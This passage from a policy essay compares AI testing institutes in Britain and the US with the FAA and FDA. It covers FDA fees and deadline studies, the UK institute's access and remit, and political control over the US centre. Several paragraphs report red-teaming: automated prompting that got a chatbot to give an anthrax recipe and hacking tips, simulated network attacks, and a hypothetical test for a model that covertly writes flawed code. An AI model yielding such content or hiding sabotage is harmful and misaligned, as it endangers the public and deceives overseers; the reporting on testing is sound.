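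Fees now supply just over half of the agency's budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) puts them at $3.641 billion out of $7.069 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. The fee total includes fees on tobacco, medical devices and other products. In the human drugs programme, fees provide $1.813 billion out of $2.498 billion, or about 73 per cent, up from 65 per cent in 2021. Taxpayers' contribution to that programme fell from $689 million to $685 million over the same five years, so fees account for all of the programme's growth.

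The median FDA review fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 fee law to 9.9 months after another law passed in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024), which examined all 1,355 new products approved from 1980 to 2022. Fees and deadlines can't explain the whole drop, because the 2012 law also made it easier for drugs to qualify for faster routes to approval. But the guide for emergency physicians gives a median of 17 months within two years of the fee law, which suggests that the bargain shortened reviews quickly.

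### Were drugs approved near the deadline less safe?

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two co-authors, Zucker and Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials said they could not reproduce the numbers. One of them, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the comparison group contained only the small minority of drugs approved at other times.

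Carpenter admitted some of the errors, said that the FDA's own records also contained errors, and published new figures. These showed that 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He said the study's conclusion still held.

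In a more ambitious 2012 study, Carpenter and different co-authors first looked at the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and about twelve times as likely as in month eight. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such pattern. Approvals of ordinary drugs bunched at month 12, then at month 10 after the limit changed, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline.

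The authors then compared what happened to 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onward, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, the year, whether the drug was a priority, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's number of previous approvals. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The FDA also issued more safety alerts about them. There was no significant difference in how often particular dosage forms were withdrawn from sale.

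Based on data from the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and colleagues suspect that in the final stage of review, as a deadline approaches, reviewers may give too little attention to warning labels and to plans for managing a drug's risks. Even a drug that deserves approval could then reach doctors with inadequate instructions.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed these results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the data set contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious variables that could explain the link. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found the relationship "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had also taken part in the 2008 dispute, on the FDA's side, which is a reason to examine the choice of variables closely but doesn't make the objections wrong.

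Other researchers found a smaller link. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covered 222 products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and his colleagues counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications over a median of nearly 12 years. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest.

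The last result makes it unlikely that speed alone is dangerous. Deadlines may coincide with safety problems without causing them, if reviewers approve simple cases quickly and take until the deadline on difficult ones, which are riskier anyway. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline. They still found more problems in the deadline group. On balance, there is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, but only suggestive and contested evidence that they made its decisions worse.

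### What the new reviewers were hired to do

The fee law kept the FDA's legal standard that a drug must be safe and effective. But it gave companies a say in how the agency measured its own performance, and they wanted it to measure speed. A missed deadline is obvious at once, and Congress can cut off the fees, while a bad approval may take years to come to light and may never be traced to a hurried week of review. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this difference pushes an agency toward meeting the deadline, whatever its staff think of their mission.

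The FDA's experience is a problem for the neutrality claim's advice to build capacity first and choose the goal later. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and industry fees helped pay for the additional staff. The reviewers could have used their skills for several goals, such as watching for problems in drugs already on sale, but their funding came with a particular task and a timetable.

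The terms of the fees can also affect work that companies don't pay for. The law sets conditions meant to ensure that fees add to public funding rather than replace it. Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that in 2025 FDA employees worried the agency would struggle to meet some of these conditions under the House's proposed 2026 budget unless it cut work other than reviews. So a rule written to protect public funding might have shifted still more of the agency's effort toward reviews.

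RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that company negotiators have questioned the FDA's rising costs in talks over the next agreement, and that officials have had to explain pay rises, leave payouts and severance. Companies have an understandable interest in how the FDA spends their money, but it is odd for a regulator to have to defend its payroll to the firms whose products it judges.

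BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the fees with substantially eliminating the "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer than patients abroad for new medicines. Patients can die waiting for a good drug, as well as from taking a bad one. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may do more good than harm if the gain in speed is large enough. If Congress would not have paid for the reviewers itself, the realistic alternative to the fees was a slower agency with fewer staff.

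The design of the fees also limits the influence of any one company. Only 20 per cent of prescription-drug fee revenue comes from applications, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The other 80 per cent comes from annual programme fees, so little of the money depends on a particular review. The fee negotiations can also cover safety. In the latest commitment letter, the FDA promised to use more evidence from ordinary medical practice in its system for detecting problems after approval. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* proposes using the negotiations to change the agency's priorities if Congress won't fund it entirely from taxes. That could work, but the companies would still take part in the negotiations.

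### How far the comparison with AI goes

The FAA and the FDA can both legally block a product before it is sold. Boeing could not put the 737 MAX into service without a certificate, and a drug company cannot market a new medicine without approval. Even when they rely on industry for staff or money, these agencies can refuse permission. Such reliance is riskier for an AI testing institute without a veto, because it has less to bargain with if the relationship goes bad.

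Both agencies also began with settled standards. Boeing's delegated employees checked designs against published airworthiness rules, and FDA reviewers judge clinical trials by methods companies know in advance. Industry help could change how quickly or carefully staff applied these standards, but it could less easily change the standards themselves. People who test frontier AI are still working out what a model should have to pass, so companies that provide the testers' staff or funding might shape the test itself. The same problem arises when developers pay their auditors.

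The older regulators can also learn from failure more easily. Investigators can usually establish why an airliner crashed, and the FDA records when it withdraws a drug or adds a warning. Carpenter and his critics used those records to study more than a thousand approvals, and still could not agree on whether the deadlines did harm. An AI regulator that took industry money in exchange for deadlines would have far fewer decisions to study, and no established way of counting the bad ones.

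## Britain: a well-funded testing institute beside stretched regulators

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so AI companies don't have the leverage over its budget that drug companies have over the FDA's. But the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it, and it can't order a developer to fix a fault or delay a launch. British regulators can investigate companies for what they do with AI, and some can impose fines. None has a general power to keep a dangerous model off the market, and one has had the same budget since 2012.

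### From one researcher to about a hundred

The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. At a House of Lords hearing, a committee member said the taskforce had shifted toward safety and risk once it was established, and asked whether the government wanted Britain to be a hub for AI safety or to profit from the technology. Viscount Camrose, answering for the government, said it didn't have to choose, because AI had to be safe before people would adopt it.

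In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government relaunched the taskforce as the AI Safety Institute. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair recalled that the science department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. A 2026 New York Times report, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. That September, a Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint counted more than 100 technical staff alone.

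The AI Security Institute's annual budget is less clear. Its *Careers* page mentions £100 million in initial funding and commitments to more on a similar scale, but gives no yearly figure. The Bloomberg column reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year to spend, so the 2025 money would last between three and four years. The New York Times puts its total government backing at £360 million. On any of these figures, the institute has far more money than its American counterpart, whose budget both articles put at about $10 million a year.

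In the 2024 progress report, the chair wrote that Britain was building capacity before legislating because premature or very broad regulation could damage innovation. The chair described the institute's core work as measuring risks to inform policymakers. This is close to the neutrality claim, since ministers could decide later what to do with the measurements.

### Why specialists joined

The institute's chair described it as "a startup inside the government". Its weakness as an employer is pay, as it is for the EU's AI unit. According to the Bloomberg column, many of the institute's staff, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took a pay cut to join.

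In return, according to its careers page, the institute offers privileged access to the companies' best models, priority use of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, and opportunities to publish. It also promises technical staff the resources to work quickly. Many technical jobs are open to people of nearly any nationality, which is unusual for work so close to the security services. In 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit Americans who already worked in the field.

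Some people also join for the mission. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, chose the institute over a tech job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. He now leads a team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. Hires like Davies show that a government can recruit good specialists without matching company salaries, though we can't tell from them how many others turned the institute down.

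Public funding doesn't remove the risk of regulatory capture through staff movement, since a tester may hope to return to the company whose model she is testing. The Bloomberg column adds that staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and discuss their worries about new models privately. The public therefore depends on what the institute decides to publish.

### What the institute tests

In May 2024 the institute made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. Testers give Inspect a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. They can then run the same test on other models, and outsiders can repeat it. If a later government closed the institute, other testers could keep using Inspect.

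The institute published its first technical results at the same time. In April 2024 it had tested publicly available models' abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomous action, as well as the strength of their safeguards. Some models could supply knowledge useful for both good and harm, but they struggled in other areas. Even basic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, worked on the models.

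Two years later, safeguards still failed, though the attacks had become more elaborate. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Davies's team also took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. By then the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

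While these tests measure whether a model will help an attacker, others measure how much of an attack it can carry out alone. In April and May 2026, the institute ran models through a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In such exercises, an AI agent has to find a weakness, exploit it to get further into the network, and repeat this until it reaches its target. Testers can record how many steps the agent completes and how often it reaches the end.

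A long attack is a demanding test because small chances of failure add up. Suppose an agent has the same chance of completing each step, and a single failure ends the attempt. With a 95 per cent chance at each step, it would complete all 32 steps in about 19 per cent of attempts (0.95³²). With a 98 per cent chance, it would do so in about 52 per cent. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a model much more dangerous. A real attacker can also try again, and ten independent attempts at 19 per cent each would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

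These figures are only illustrative, because steps differ in difficulty and a good agent can recover from some mistakes. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one, where staff might notice the intruder and shut it out.

### Access by agreement

At Bletchley, leading companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with governments on safety evaluations. Under this voluntary arrangement, a company lets the institute test a model before launch. If the institute finds a problem, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. The company then decides whether to release the model.

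By early 2024, the institute had tested one frontier model before its release. But that year the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing news reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had not given the testing institute the early access it had requested to their latest models. Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee had raised the same concern.

By 2026 access had improved. In February Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to reform the institute's design to improve it (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States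 to receive the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Its two anonymous sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had openly limited its newly released Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations.

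On 12 October Narayan said that the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the companies to "retain access", and that the institute was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* described the institute as having access "once again", which suggests that its access had been interrupted, even though its staff were as skilled in September as they had been in April.

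### From safety to security

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Narayan, who was not yet the minister when the name was chosen, gave Parliament a second-hand account of the reasons for it. He said that AI increasingly had implications for national security and that the government wanted the institute to stay focused on them. He thought the name had probably also helped attract certain kinds of recruit.

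The change was less abrupt than the new name suggests. In 2024 the institute's advisory board already included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Its first published tests covered cyberattacks and dangerous chemistry and biology. Most of its specialists could presumably continue their existing work, and the neutrality claim holds up fairly well for that work.

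Critics objected that AI was already discriminating against people, and that a public body with rare expertise should not exclude this from its remit. Lazar and Nelson had argued similarly in 2023 against a narrowly technical view of safety. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of such harm in February 2026. A Home Office study had found that a facial recognition algorithm used on the police national database produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9 per cent. An Uber Eats driver had been unable to log on to work because facial recognition software didn't recognise him.

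Under its new remit, the institute still studied some of AI's effects on society. In December 2025 it published research on AI and political persuasion, and found that nearly one in ten people in Britain used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. It also has a unit on societal harms that works with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Bias in decisions about jobs, policing or benefits largely fell to other bodies.

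There is a reasonable case for that division. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued that testing a model like GPT-4 reveals very little about the overall safety of an app built on it, because much depends on where and how people use the app. A model that behaves well in a laboratory might still treat applicants unfairly when a council combines it with poor-quality housing records. A regulator that can obtain those records may be able to investigate better than the testing institute, if it has enough staff.

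### What the regulators have and lack

Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), but none that deals only with AI. Three of them, each with different problems, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

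The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law in Great Britain. Mary-Ann Stephenson, its chair, said its budget was set in 2012 at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. It had stayed at that figure since, while the Commission took on extra duties such as gender pay gap reporting. Stephenson called this a 35 per cent cut and expected only a small cost-of-living increase in the next financial year.

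The Commission can demand evidence about a system that seems to discriminate, and Stephenson said that on bias it lacked capacity more than powers. The Uber Eats driver could afford to go to court only because the Commission supported him. Cases like his need lawyers and investigators, whom the testing institute can't replace. A tenth of the institute's reported annual budget would increase the Commission's by nearly 40 per cent. This shows how little it would cost to strengthen the neglected work, though it doesn't mean the institute took the Commission's money.

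The government had also promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review. Stephenson said it had not done so with the Commission.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law across the economy. William Malcolm, its executive director of regulatory risk and innovation, said that it could always do more with more money but generally had the powers it needed. New legislation would let it compel witnesses and require a company to pay for a technical report by a third party. In principle, the ICO could then investigate how a developer built and tested its model even if it lacked the engineers to do all the work itself. But its remit covers personal data, and Malcolm accepted that wider questions about regulating models were still open.

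Ofcom is better staffed. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said it had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. But it is responsible for about 150,000 online services, many of them small, and its powers apply to uses of AI in the sectors it regulates. Some chatbots and image generators weren't clearly covered by its online safety rules, and the government has since sought powers to extend those rules to more chatbots.

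| Body | What it covers | What it can do | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Frontier models, with a focus on security | Test by agreement, advise ministers | Legal power and guaranteed access |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination and human rights | Gather evidence, enforce equality law, support court cases | Money and staff |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Personal data throughout the economy | Investigate and, under new law, require technical reports | Authority over risks that don't involve personal data |
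| Ofcom | Online safety and communications | Fine companies, ask courts to restrict access to a service | Authority over models before they become products |

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines and asked whether any of the three regulators could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Stephenson said the Commission could not. Malcolm said organisations had to consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but that it had no veto. Breeze didn't answer the question, but Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom has no such power either.

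The regulators preferred better coordination to a single AI regulator. They argued that bodies that know a particular sector should keep the main role because AI is useful in so many settings. Breeze said the institute's work was very useful to Ofcom, which has no powers over the models themselves. This supports the argument, made in defence of the neutrality claim, that a central team's expertise can serve many regulators. Ofcom has 60 AI specialists to use the institute's findings, so it benefits more than a Commission without the staff to pursue them could.

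Nobody seems to have identified all the gaps in the UK's AI regulation. In 2024 a Commons committee welcomed the previous government's decision to carry out a regulatory gap analysis, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. When Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP, asked Narayan in February 2026 whether anyone had completed it, he said he had not seen a single analysis covering all of AI. His department had looked for gaps in online safety, found one concerning chatbots and acted on it. He couldn't say whether regulators outside his department had done the same.

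### A new home near the prime minister

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department that had housed the institute. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office. The core of the Cabinet Office is now part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so some accounts place the institute there.

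Being closer to the prime minister could help the institute's findings reach the people who make decisions. But the Cabinet Office is now also responsible for getting civil servants to use more AI, and the new office includes an AI Taskforce meant to promote growth and transform public services. If the institute found a serious fault in a model that departments were about to adopt, it would be awkward for its own parent department. It is too early to tell whether the move has affected any test.

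The institute had no founding law, so ministers renamed and moved it without asking Parliament to change one. It has so far kept its money and staff through these changes, but it has no more legal protection against a future minister with different priorities than it had in 2023.

### What Parliament proposed

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published the results of its inquiry on 14 September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says existing laws apply to AI mainly once someone uses it, so responsibility falls more on users than on designers. It also points out that regulators can't test systems before release or stop the release of those with unacceptable risks. The ICO had been less worried, telling the committee that the challenges AI posed to privacy and data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to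 Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

The committee wants an AI Bill with obligations that increase with risk. Low-risk systems would face few requirements, while systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance. The law would ban some uses after a public consultation. Candidates for a ban include subliminal techniques and improper profiling, and Mondaq's summary also lists the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks, and people would have to be told when a system that could significantly affect them was in use.

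A single independent body, established by statute, would oversee all this. It would write codes of practice, monitor harms, hear concerns and punish wrongdoing. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said it should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

These proposals would restore the subjects that the institute's 2025 remit left out, but they would give one body a very wide range of work. Some of its staff would need to understand how a model might help someone build a weapon, and others how an algorithm denies someone a benefit. The regulators had warned against centralising too much, and Stephenson had said the government should first fund the bodies it already had. A new regulator that competed with those bodies for the same few specialists could make the shortage worse.

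The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later concentrated on frontier safety in its report *Guardrails for Growth*, which identifies ten weaknesses, including a lack of legal power to obtain models and no mandatory incident reporting. The report recommends a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, block deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

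Under this plan the AI Security Institute would stay separate and provide technical evidence. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. This answers the question of purpose more clearly than Britain has so far. The institute's staff can measure how often a model completes a simulated attack, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable.

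### Should the institute have legal powers?

The government once planned to give the institute a statutory basis, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The plan was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it would not necessarily have made the institute a regulator, but it would have made its purpose harder to change. The promised legislation has been slow to arrive, and one witness told Parliament in October 2025 that ministers expected the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

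ControlAI, which lobbies for strict limits on advanced AI, proposes going further and making the institute itself an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Bloomberg columnist also wants to give it more power, and questions the point of monitoring a dangerous technology that nobody can stop. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the institute does not already fill this regulatory gap, because its job is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise the government about them. He argues that the law has to apply to developers because only they can prevent some harms.

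The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow bill on frontier safety but opposes making the testing institute a regulator, arguing that this would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. An engineer may show a worrying result to testers who will help fix it, but might ask a lawyer first if those testers could block the launch. Enforcement could also slow the work. The testing institute published its findings on Mythos in six days, but a finding that stopped a company from selling a model would have to survive a challenge in court.

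These drawbacks are plausible, but there is little evidence of their size. Developers were reportedly withholding models in 2024, when the institute had no power to punish them, so goodwill did not guarantee openness. Boeing withheld information from the FAA even though the agency could have grounded its aircraft, which suggests that enforcement powers don't guarantee openness either. The FAA did, however, have a legal basis for demanding the information.

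A separate regulator would only partly protect the institute's relationship with developers. Companies would soon treat the institute as the regulator's laboratory if it had to pass on everything it learned, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator would have to hire its own specialists and repeat the tests. The law could instead require the institute to report only findings above a level of danger disclosed to developers in advance, so that routine faults could stay within the voluntary arrangement.

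A legal duty to provide access would be most useful when a developer is reluctant to cooperate. A company that wanted to sell its model in Britain would have to let the institute test it first, and its managers could no longer end the tests just by changing their minds. The duty could also specify how much time testers get and which version of the model they test. It would not require giving the institute power to penalise companies for what it finds.

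It would do less against a reluctant foreign government. If the White House asked an American company to withhold a model and British law required the company to share it, the company could postpone the British launch. Mythos 5.1 shows how weak a condition on British sales could be, because no organisation outside the United States had the model. Parliament could try to reach companies through their British offices, but the companies would then face conflicting demands from two governments, and the American government has more power over them.

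The government has not yet decided whether to legislate. Narayan told Reuters in August that it would consider a law requiring tests before deployment if that became the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In October he told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

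The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to pursue access to models through diplomacy as well as law. It has asked them to publish within three months their aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, including cooperation on such access. An agreement with Washington could protect the institute from another request like the one in September, which a British statute alone could not do.

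## The United States: one federal institute, several mandates

The US federal testing body has had three names in three years. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Like its British counterpart, it tests unreleased models only when developers agree and has no founding law, so officials have been able to change its purpose by announcement. In 2026 the White House also stopped it from publishing its findings, without changing its purpose.

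| Name | From | Who set the purpose | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | President Biden's administration, under an executive order | Research and safety, including risks to national security, public safety and civil rights |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Voluntary standards, national-security tests, assessment of foreign AI, support for US innovation |
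| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | October 2026 | Commerce, with growing control from the White House | No new list of tasks reported with the name |

### From safety to standards

ExecutiveGov's *OMB's Director of AI Conrad Stosz Moves to NIST to Lead Policy* (2024) describes the first institute's aims as advancing research, promoting AI safety and reducing risks to national security, public safety and civil rights. More than 200 AI developers and researchers joined its consortium to develop standards for responsible AI. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

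In January 2025, his first week back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. The institute survived, but its staff did not join the American delegation to an international AI summit in Paris the next month. On 3 June Lutnick renamed it CAISI and changed its purpose. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation while ensuring that AI systems met national-security standards.

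The Commerce Department's list of tasks was less dramatic than Lutnick's statement. CAISI was to help companies write voluntary security standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. The standards would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the misuse of chemistry. Much of this could continue earlier work, and a year later OpenAI and Anthropic still had working relationships with the centre that dated from the Biden administration.

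Civil rights did not appear among the reported tasks, just as bias had dropped out of the British institute's remit four months earlier. CAISI also gained the task of assessing foreign AI systems, including how widely people were adopting them and whether they contained backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker can use. The department wanted CAISI to represent American interests abroad and guard against what it considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

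### Correcting overreach or redirecting a safety body

In Lutnick's account, the 2025 change returned the institute to security and standards after a period of overreach. There is a reasonable case for this emphasis. NIST mainly works on measurement and voluntary standards, and $10 million a year is a small budget for covering national security, public safety and civil rights together. Several agencies already enforce discrimination law, but few other civilian offices could test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

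The charge of overreach is harder to support. The institute had no regulatory powers, so it could not have stopped an innovator who ignored it. Its guidelines might still have put some pressure on companies, because customers and courts can start treating a voluntary standard as normal practice, and Congress could later have made it compulsory. But in his statement, Lutnick gave no example of a product the institute had delayed or anyone it had censored.

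On the other reading, the administration redirected a body built to find dangers toward helping American companies compete. CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation is better evidence for this than the removal of "safety" from its name. If CAISI found that an American model readily helped people break into computer networks, a European regulator could cite the finding to justify stricter rules, which CAISI was supposed to oppose. Even if its testers worked honestly, their superiors would have a motive to keep the finding quiet.

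Each reading explains part of the change. The staff could keep running many of the same tests, which fits the neutrality claim, but Lutnick had changed whose interests the results were meant to serve.

### Testing a rival's models

Concern about Chinese competition helped to bring about the new mandate, according to Investing News Network. Assessing a Chinese model takes many of the same people, computers and mock networks as assessing an American one. Access can be easier, because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. CAISI can download these models, run them on its own machines and examine their internals without permission, whereas it needs OpenAI's agreement to do the same with an unreleased OpenAI model.

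American and Chinese models are difficult to compare fairly. An American company may sell its model as an online service with added filters on requests and answers, while a downloaded Chinese model may have none. If testers send both the same harmful requests, the American product may refuse more often because of its filters. That result helps a department choose between the two products, but it doesn't show which company trained the safer model. A good report would state whether it was comparing the products or the models themselves.

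Suppose testers looking for hidden behaviour suspect that a model writes worse code for organisations that a foreign government dislikes. They ask it for 500 programs for a neutral charity and 500 similar programs for a disfavoured one. They find security flaws in 40 (8 per cent) of the first set and 60 (12 per cent) of the second. If the model treated both charities alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3.5 per cent of the time.

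That is fairly good evidence only if the testers made few comparisons. If they tried 20 unrelated topics and the model was fair on all of them, they would have about a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one gap this striking (1 − 0.965²⁰). A centre told to look for flaws in foreign models has a reason to report that gap and leave out the other 19 comparisons. It can guard against this by publishing its plan beforehand, reporting every comparison and running the same test on American models. The 2025 task list covers domestic systems as well as foreign ones.

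There is political demand for such findings. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports on a bill that would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. A careful test would help members of Congress who have to vote on the bill and federal agencies that want to know what they would be giving up. American companies that sell competing models would benefit from a test whether or not it was careful.

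### The White House takes over the results

In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became CAISI's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

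That spring, Lutnick also invited Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the centre with him, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report by the news site The Information.

In May the centre announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told it to take the announcement down until they had finished an executive order on advanced AI security. Trump signed the order on 2 June. MeriTalk reports that it directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order says that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

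Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The centre kept testing models and advising agencies in private. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo published the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not CAISI.

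There are good reasons for more secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker, and intelligence agencies know about threats that a civilian tester may not be allowed to hear about. But Britain's institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos within days, so a testing body can apparently publish something useful even about a model that is very good at hacking. The White House could have withheld the dangerous details and let CAISI publish the rest. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

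OpenAI defended the centre and asked for it to have more money and responsibility. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that CAISI could do sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI may also have preferred a familiar civilian tester to a security agency that might try to slow a launch. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could hold back innovation whoever ran it. These disputes suggest that it matters who controls a given set of testers.

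The halt also makes the centre less useful to other testers, because a state agency or a private auditor can't copy a method that the federal centre doesn't share. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Testers have to examine every step, and there is still no standard process for doing so, which is the kind of measurement problem NIST exists to solve.

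### A new name, and a plan to move officials

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order promoting the term "Super Intelligence" in place of artificial intelligence. NIST's general web page on its AI work, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. In October CAISI became CAISSI. The Associated Press and Reuters both use the new name, but neither mentions a new list of tasks.

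On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the change was needed because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Neither the White House nor the department immediately commented to Reuters.

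The Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This supports the claim that control is moving toward the White House, but it doesn't confirm that the three officials have left the Commerce Department.

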